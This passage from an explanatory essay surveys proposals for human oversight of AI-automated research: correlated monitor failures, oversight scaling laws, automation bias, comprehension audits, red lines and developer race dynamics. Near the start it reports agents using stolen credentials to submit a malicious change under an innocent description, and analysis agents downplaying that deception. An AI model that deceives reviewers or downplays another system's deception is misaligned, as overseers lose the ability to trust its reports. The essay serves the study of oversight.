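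METR's analysis agents made the investigation possible in the time available, but they overlooked data and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

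METR found no specific evidence that its analysis agents had lied, but it could not be confident of detecting a lie. The episode also shows why a second check by the same model adds less protection than it seems to. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% of attacks get past both when their misses are independent, but nearly 10% may when they tend to miss the same attacks. Monitors from different developers could help, unless they were trained on much the same data.

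#### How far a weaker overseer can reach

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight fails as the gap in ability between an overseer and a stronger system grows. They treated oversight as a contest between the two, with Elo ratings as in chess, and had language models play four games. In one, a model hid a flaw in a program and the overseer had to find it. In another, the overseer judged a debate.

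Engels and colleagues also considered chains of overseers, in which people trust one model to check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Shorter steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. They calculated how often the best chain would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In an ordinary contest, a player with that advantage wins about ten times for each loss. The overseers would succeed 52% of the time in the debate game, but only 10% of the time at finding hidden flaws, and about 14% and 9% of the time in the two other games. All four rates fell as the gap widened.

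These games are simpler than real oversight, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. A real overseer may also have advantages that a player lacks, such as many chances to test the system or access to its weights. The exact success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well oversight would work at a particular laboratory. The differences between the games are more useful, because they suggest that success depends heavily on the task and that a method that works for debates may fail for code.

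Better methods could improve the odds, and AI might help to invent them. The most encouraging evidence so far comes from Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, Claude agents that worked on a small version of the oversight problem, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. They recovered nearly all of the performance gap. But people could score their work because they already had the correct answers. If no person can check a future system's answer, nobody will be able to calculate how much of the gap an overseer has closed.

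#### Who checks the last overseer?

If one AI system checks another, someone still has to decide whether to trust the checker, and adding a third system only moves that decision to the third. Conitzer finds the same problem in proposals to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. If people hand over all of it, building the AI that takes over is the last alignment research they do, and they have to get it right without further help. He thinks automated research would be better than nothing if self-improvement went ahead anyway. But leading models have recently failed in ways that he doubts anyone had clearly anticipated, which is a reason to keep people involved.

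A person who has the final say may not provide much protection. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail to someone an opaque program has labelled "high-risk". He doubts that the judge would often overrule the label. This is an illustration, but experiments have similarly found that people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias.

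In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans by how likely they were to show cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main part of the experiment wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

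More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They also knew their field well and had the scan in front of them. An engineer reading an AI's report on a system that nobody understands has less to compare it with, and may have lost some of the skill needed to challenge it. However, the experiment covered single decisions under test conditions, and reviewers might become more sceptical if they regularly learned which suggestions had been wrong.

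The method used in the experiment can also test an overseer, human or artificial. A company can plant faults in an AI system's work and count how many the overseer finds, without knowing how the overseer reaches its verdicts. If the overseer catches 95 of 100 planted faults, the company has some reason to rely on it for faults of that sort. But people can plant only faults they can think of, and a system more capable than they are could produce others.

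## Proposals for keeping people informed and in charge

Several proposals for keeping people in charge of AI research specify what people should know or measure, but not what should happen if they fall short. For example, a company might plant faults in an AI system's work to test whether its overseers catch them, and find that they miss half, but nothing obliges the company to act on the result.

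| Proposal | What it would require | Who would check | What failure would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audits | Researchers explain a piece of their work without AI help | Independent auditors | A halt to the work and to releases that depend on it |
| Minimum threshold of understanding | People who answer for AI-assisted work can check and reconstruct it unaided | Their own institution | A redesigned workflow, a narrower role or someone else in charge |
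| The 2024 red line | Human approval and assistance whenever AI copies or improves itself | Nobody named in the line itself | No penalty in the line itself |
| Measures of research automation | Companies track how much research AI does and how well people oversee it | Companies, with some outside corroboration | Nothing yet |
| Safety cases | A developer argues from evidence that it is safe to continue | Ideally, reviewers outside the company | Training or release has to wait |
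| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside a laboratory with access like an employee's | The evaluators | Whatever the laboratory has agreed to |
| Co-improvement | Developers build AI to do research with people | Nobody | Nothing |

### Comprehension audits

The most detailed proposal comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who found that people now comment less on each line of code in open-source AI projects. They would audit one "contribution" at a time, meaning a piece of work that changes what a company builds or believes. A contribution might be a new way of training a model, or an experiment and its conclusion, and may involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would be responsible for all of it, however much AI did.

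An audit would go roughly like this:

1. Outside auditors, who already know the laboratory's systems and can read its code and documents, choose a contribution. They pick some at random and others because there are signs that nobody looked at the work closely.
2. They study its code, results and history without telling the people responsible.
3. They call those people to a meeting at short notice. It lasts perhaps ninety minutes.
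4. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display documents, but not to analyse them or to answer questions.
5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, which the team can appeal.

The audit tests whether people understand their work, and poor scientific judgement is not a reason to fail them. Suppose a team has built a filter that removes duplicate documents from training data. Its members describe the design well, but when an auditor asks what the filter does with two translations of the same article, nobody knows, because an agent chose that rule. If the rule is central to the design, the team fails. Bodkin and colleagues give two fictional cases. In one, as in this example, the gap appears only under a follow-up question. In the other, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes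 because it understands exactly what it put off.

At least one person has to know the answer for each important aspect. The team needs to understand the design, the code and the process it followed thoroughly, and to be familiar with the results. It doesn't have to explain what happens inside the model beyond what the field generally understands. This makes the standard achievable, but audits therefore mainly test knowledge of the design. OpenAI's staff could have passed an audit of their reward for playful answers without knowing that it would make ChatGPT mention goblins so often.

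After a failure, the team has to stop developing the contribution, and the company has to pause every release that depends on it, including internal releases, until the auditors have verified that the team understands the work. A team that doesn't attend a meeting in time faces the same pause. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

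#### How many audits are enough?

Auditors can't examine everything. If a share f of contributions would fail, and they choose n at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 25%, the probability that 17 audits find at least one failure is 1 − 0.75^17, or about 99%. With f = 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same probability. A laboratory that passes all 17 audits could still have a true failure rate as high as about 16% at the 95% confidence level. A random sample of this size would expose a laboratory that had lost track of much of its own work, but it could easily miss one badly understood component, so auditors would also follow up warning signs.

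#### Cramming and cost

Bodkin and colleagues argue that short notice and unexpected follow-up questions make it difficult to cram for an audit, and that auditors would look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it. The method can also tolerate some cramming. If a quarter of contributions deserved to fail but half of the teams responsible for them passed by cramming, 17 audits would still find at least one failure about 90% of the time.

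Bodkin and colleagues also want to reduce the incentive to cram by banning punishment of individuals. I suspect this would be hard to achieve, because everyone in the company would know which team had held up the release.

People are poor judges of their own understanding, so letting staff certify themselves would not be a reliable substitute for testing them. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, cites studies in which students' confidence that they had understood technical material correlated only weakly with how well they had understood it. Experienced engineers may judge themselves better than students do, but a company can't know this without testing them.

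The audits themselves would take fairly little work. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of contributions deserved to fail. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, besides training the auditors and giving them access. Halting work and releases could be a far greater burden, but the pilot would not include binding halts, so it could not measure that burden or show how people behave when a release is at stake.

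Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a leading laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if a pilot found no gaps, it could mean either that the staff understand their work well or that the audit is a bad test. Auditors could help show which is true by also examining people on work they had no part in and checking that they fail.

### How much understanding is enough?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, ask what a person has to know for their oversight to be meaningful. They call this minimum, which depends on the person's role, the "cognitive integrity threshold". Someone above it can, without AI, check more than whether an answer sounds plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop or call for help. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for being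 unable to do another.

A doctor above the threshold could still use AI for most diagnoses, but she would have to be able to list the plausible diagnoses herself, spot a contradiction in a patient's chart and know when a case needs a specialist. A hospital could test her with a chart that contains a deliberate error. A software company could plant a bug and see whether an engineer can trace it unaided.

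Lin and colleagues propose that if people fall below the threshold, the institution should change how those people work with AI, narrow their role or give the responsibility to someone else. They also argue that employers shouldn't blame people for approving work that the job gave them no real chance to understand.

Lin and colleagues believe that oversight tends to collapse suddenly, because AI makes up for whatever people have forgotten until an emergency exposes the loss. This is plausible, but it explains why people might discover the loss suddenly, and their understanding could still have declined slowly for years. Lin and colleagues have not measured where the threshold for collapse lies in any job, so an institution would have to choose a pass mark, as governments do for driving tests.

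The main practical danger is that writing explanations becomes a formality. An engineer who has to write down her assumptions before every AI answer may soon type the same sentence each time. Lin and colleagues expect this wherever employers reward speed above all. They suggest asking for such explanations only when a case is new, uncertain or high-stakes, and treating time spent on checking as part of good work. An employer in a hurry might do neither, which is a reason to prefer outside auditors who can halt a release.

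Requiring people to understand what they oversee has legal precedents. The United States examines and licenses the operators of nuclear reactors. Once Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies, developers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, will have to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. But as Bodkin and colleagues note, the article doesn't clearly specify how much understanding is enough.

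Licensing schemes like the one for nuclear reactor operators cover machines whose principles experts understand well, so examiners know the right answers. A model's behaviour emerges from training, and no examiner has a set of correct answers about why it behaves as it does. Comprehension audits concentrate on the parts of a laboratory's work that do have right answers, such as its training code.

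### Approval and measurement

A simpler idea is to require human permission. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western experts, met in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would let an AI system copy or improve itself only with "explicit human approval and assistance". The same condition applies when an AI creates a new system of similar or greater ability, so a developer couldn't avoid this rule by having its AI build a successor. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the non-profit FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

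The wording leaves open how often people have to approve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, researchers set the rules once, and software then accepted or discarded new agents for 80 rounds. If one approval at the start is enough, almost any process that a person starts will comply, but if every change needs its own approval, much current research already crosses the line. More precise wording may not solve the problem. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger people worry about.

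People can also approve what they don't understand. Conitzer worries that they will lose track of a self-improvement process but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. A required approval still gives people a chance to refuse a change they don't understand, for example because a test failed or a record is missing, so Bodkin and colleagues go too far in calling approval without comprehension meaningless. But people who understand the change have many more grounds for refusing it.

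*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, some of which would show whether oversight is keeping up. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen this gap, because AI produces more work to check and people may lose the knowledge to check it. It could also narrow it, because AI agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept.

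Three of the measures seem especially useful. One is a list of what AI systems may do without human approval, such as changing the code that runs a company's products. Another is a survey of how much AI contributed to major decisions, such as whether to launch a training run. The third is a record of faults in AI-produced work, including when people found each fault and whether anyone had reviewed the work. If reviewers used to catch 80 of every 100 known faults before release and now catch 50, oversight is probably getting worse, even if the total number of faults hasn't changed.

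Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics would show a problem only after it had developed. Companies would collect most of the data and might understate how much they had automated. The metrics could also barely register the most important change. If choosing research directions were the only task left to people, automating it might greatly accelerate progress but hardly alter the metrics.

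Nobody has decided how to respond to a bad reading, and Chan and colleagues leave this to future work. Bodkin and colleagues object that no one knows which value would mean too much risk. The measures are therefore a poor basis for an automatic halt, but auditors could still use them to decide where to look, and governments could use confidential reports to compare companies.

### Safety cases and evaluators inside laboratories

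A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has called for safety cases before frontier training continues. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can't continue training without a good argument for doing so.

A developer could make a safety case without explaining the model, for example by arguing that the developer's monitors and access controls would stop an agent from doing serious damage whatever its aims. Researchers have sketched an argument of this kind, but Bodkin and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated one that works. They would keep human oversight mandatory unless a strong safety case showed it was unnecessary.

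The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and knows far more about the system than any reviewer does, so reviewers need access to the laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic also called on governments to require it. Both commitments are voluntary. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work, though evaluators with that much access would be well placed to test this.

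The terms of access matter too. In METR's two recent investigations, Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and OpenAI limited which questions METR could study.

Evaluators also depend on the laboratories for future work. Because there are only a few leading laboratories, an evaluator that offends one may lose much of its access or income. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that the strongest protection would be compulsory audits in which the laboratory can't choose its auditor. They would also ban conflicts of interest, rotate auditors and have a separate board review the auditors' work. Until a system like this exists, a favourable report from an invited evaluator deserves less weight than a critical one, because the evaluator had more to lose by criticising.

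### Building AI to work with researchers

The proposals above check on people after AI has taken over much of the work. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, instead propose that developers build AI that is good at doing research with people. Developers would create tests of how well a model helps a researcher choose a problem, design an experiment or work out why it failed, then train models to do better on these tests, as they already do with coding.

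Weston and Foerster argue that this "co-improvement" would be both faster and safer than removing people from research. People and AI currently have different strengths, and people who take part in every step have more chances to steer. Their paper reports no experiments, so the claim about speed is a conjecture. The NeurIPS test gives it some support, because the agents did all the engineering but then drew conclusions from weak evidence, and a human partner might have made them start again.

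This advantage may not last. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself. Once human partners mainly slow the work down, a company racing its competitors will be tempted to leave them out. Co-improvement would then need a rule to protect it. Even so, people who had taken part until then would probably understand the system better than people who had only approved the results, and would be better able to judge whether to let it continue alone.

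### What slower progress would cost

Any rule that can halt research may also delay its benefits. If AI would have helped find a cancer drug, a year's delay could mean many more deaths. Chan and colleagues accept that automated research could bring such benefits sooner, but it could also lead sooner to AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, leaving less time to prepare. They consider the overall effect unclear. It depends partly on whether safety research and defences speed up as much as dangerous abilities do, and safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure.

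The objection applies to some proposals much more than others. A strict ban on self-improvement could stop a whole line of research, while a failed comprehension audit halts only work that its own team can't adequately explain and the releases that depend on it. Measuring automation need not delay anything. People who expect large benefits from faster research therefore have little reason to oppose measurement, and they could accept audits if failures were rare or quick to fix.

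### When one developer's restraint is enough

A developer may also refuse to slow down because its rivals won't. Conitzer examines this with a simple game in which two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gains 1, but each process started does expected harm r to both developers.

Suppose first that the harms add up. Each developer gets 1 − 2r if both start and 0 if neither does. Starting changes a developer's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other does. With r = 3/4, each developer does better by starting, but if both start, each ends up with −1/2 instead of 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With r = 3/2, starting makes a developer worse off whatever the other does.

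Now suppose that a second process adds no further harm, perhaps because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. If the rival has already started, a developer suffers r anyway, so it gains 1 by starting too. If the rival does not start, starting is worthwhile only if r is less than 1.

| Harm r, where the gain is 1 | If the harms add up | If a second process adds no harm |
|---|---|---|
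| Below 1/2 | Both start and are better off | Both start and are better off |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both start and are worse off | Both start and are better off |
| Above 1 | Both hold back, whatever the other does | Each holds back only if it expects the other to |

Conitzer compares the bottom right-hand case to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but if one will light them anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He thinks developers could end up in this position through habit, because they have always pushed ahead with less dangerous AI and expect one another to continue.

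The truth probably lies between these extremes. If a second process adds a share a of the original harm, a developer whose rival has already started does better to hold back when

a × r > 1.

When the harm is 3/2 times a developer's gain (r = 3/2), the developer has reason to hold back alone only if its own process, as the second, would add more than two-thirds of the original harm. At r = 4, the threshold falls to a quarter. So a developer that thinks the harm would far exceed its gain often has reason to hold back alone, unless its own process would add very little to the danger.

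In the other cases, the kind of agreement developers need depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each developer is tempted to cheat even if it is sure the other will comply, so the agreement needs a penalty larger than 1 − r. With r = 3/4, the penalty must be more than a quarter of the gain. In the flammable house, nobody wants to cheat on a neighbour who is complying, so good evidence of compliance could be enough. Evaluators inside both companies could supply this evidence if the companies had agreed on a clear line between ordinary research and recursive self-improvement.

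The game assumes that both developers know r and agree on it, but Conitzer's main complaint is that nobody understands the risks well enough to do that. A developer that believes r is 1/4 will start even if its rival is sure that r is 3/2. The game also counts only harm to the two developers. Most of the people a disaster would hurt are outside both companies, so a risk that makes sense for both developers could still be far too high for everyone else.
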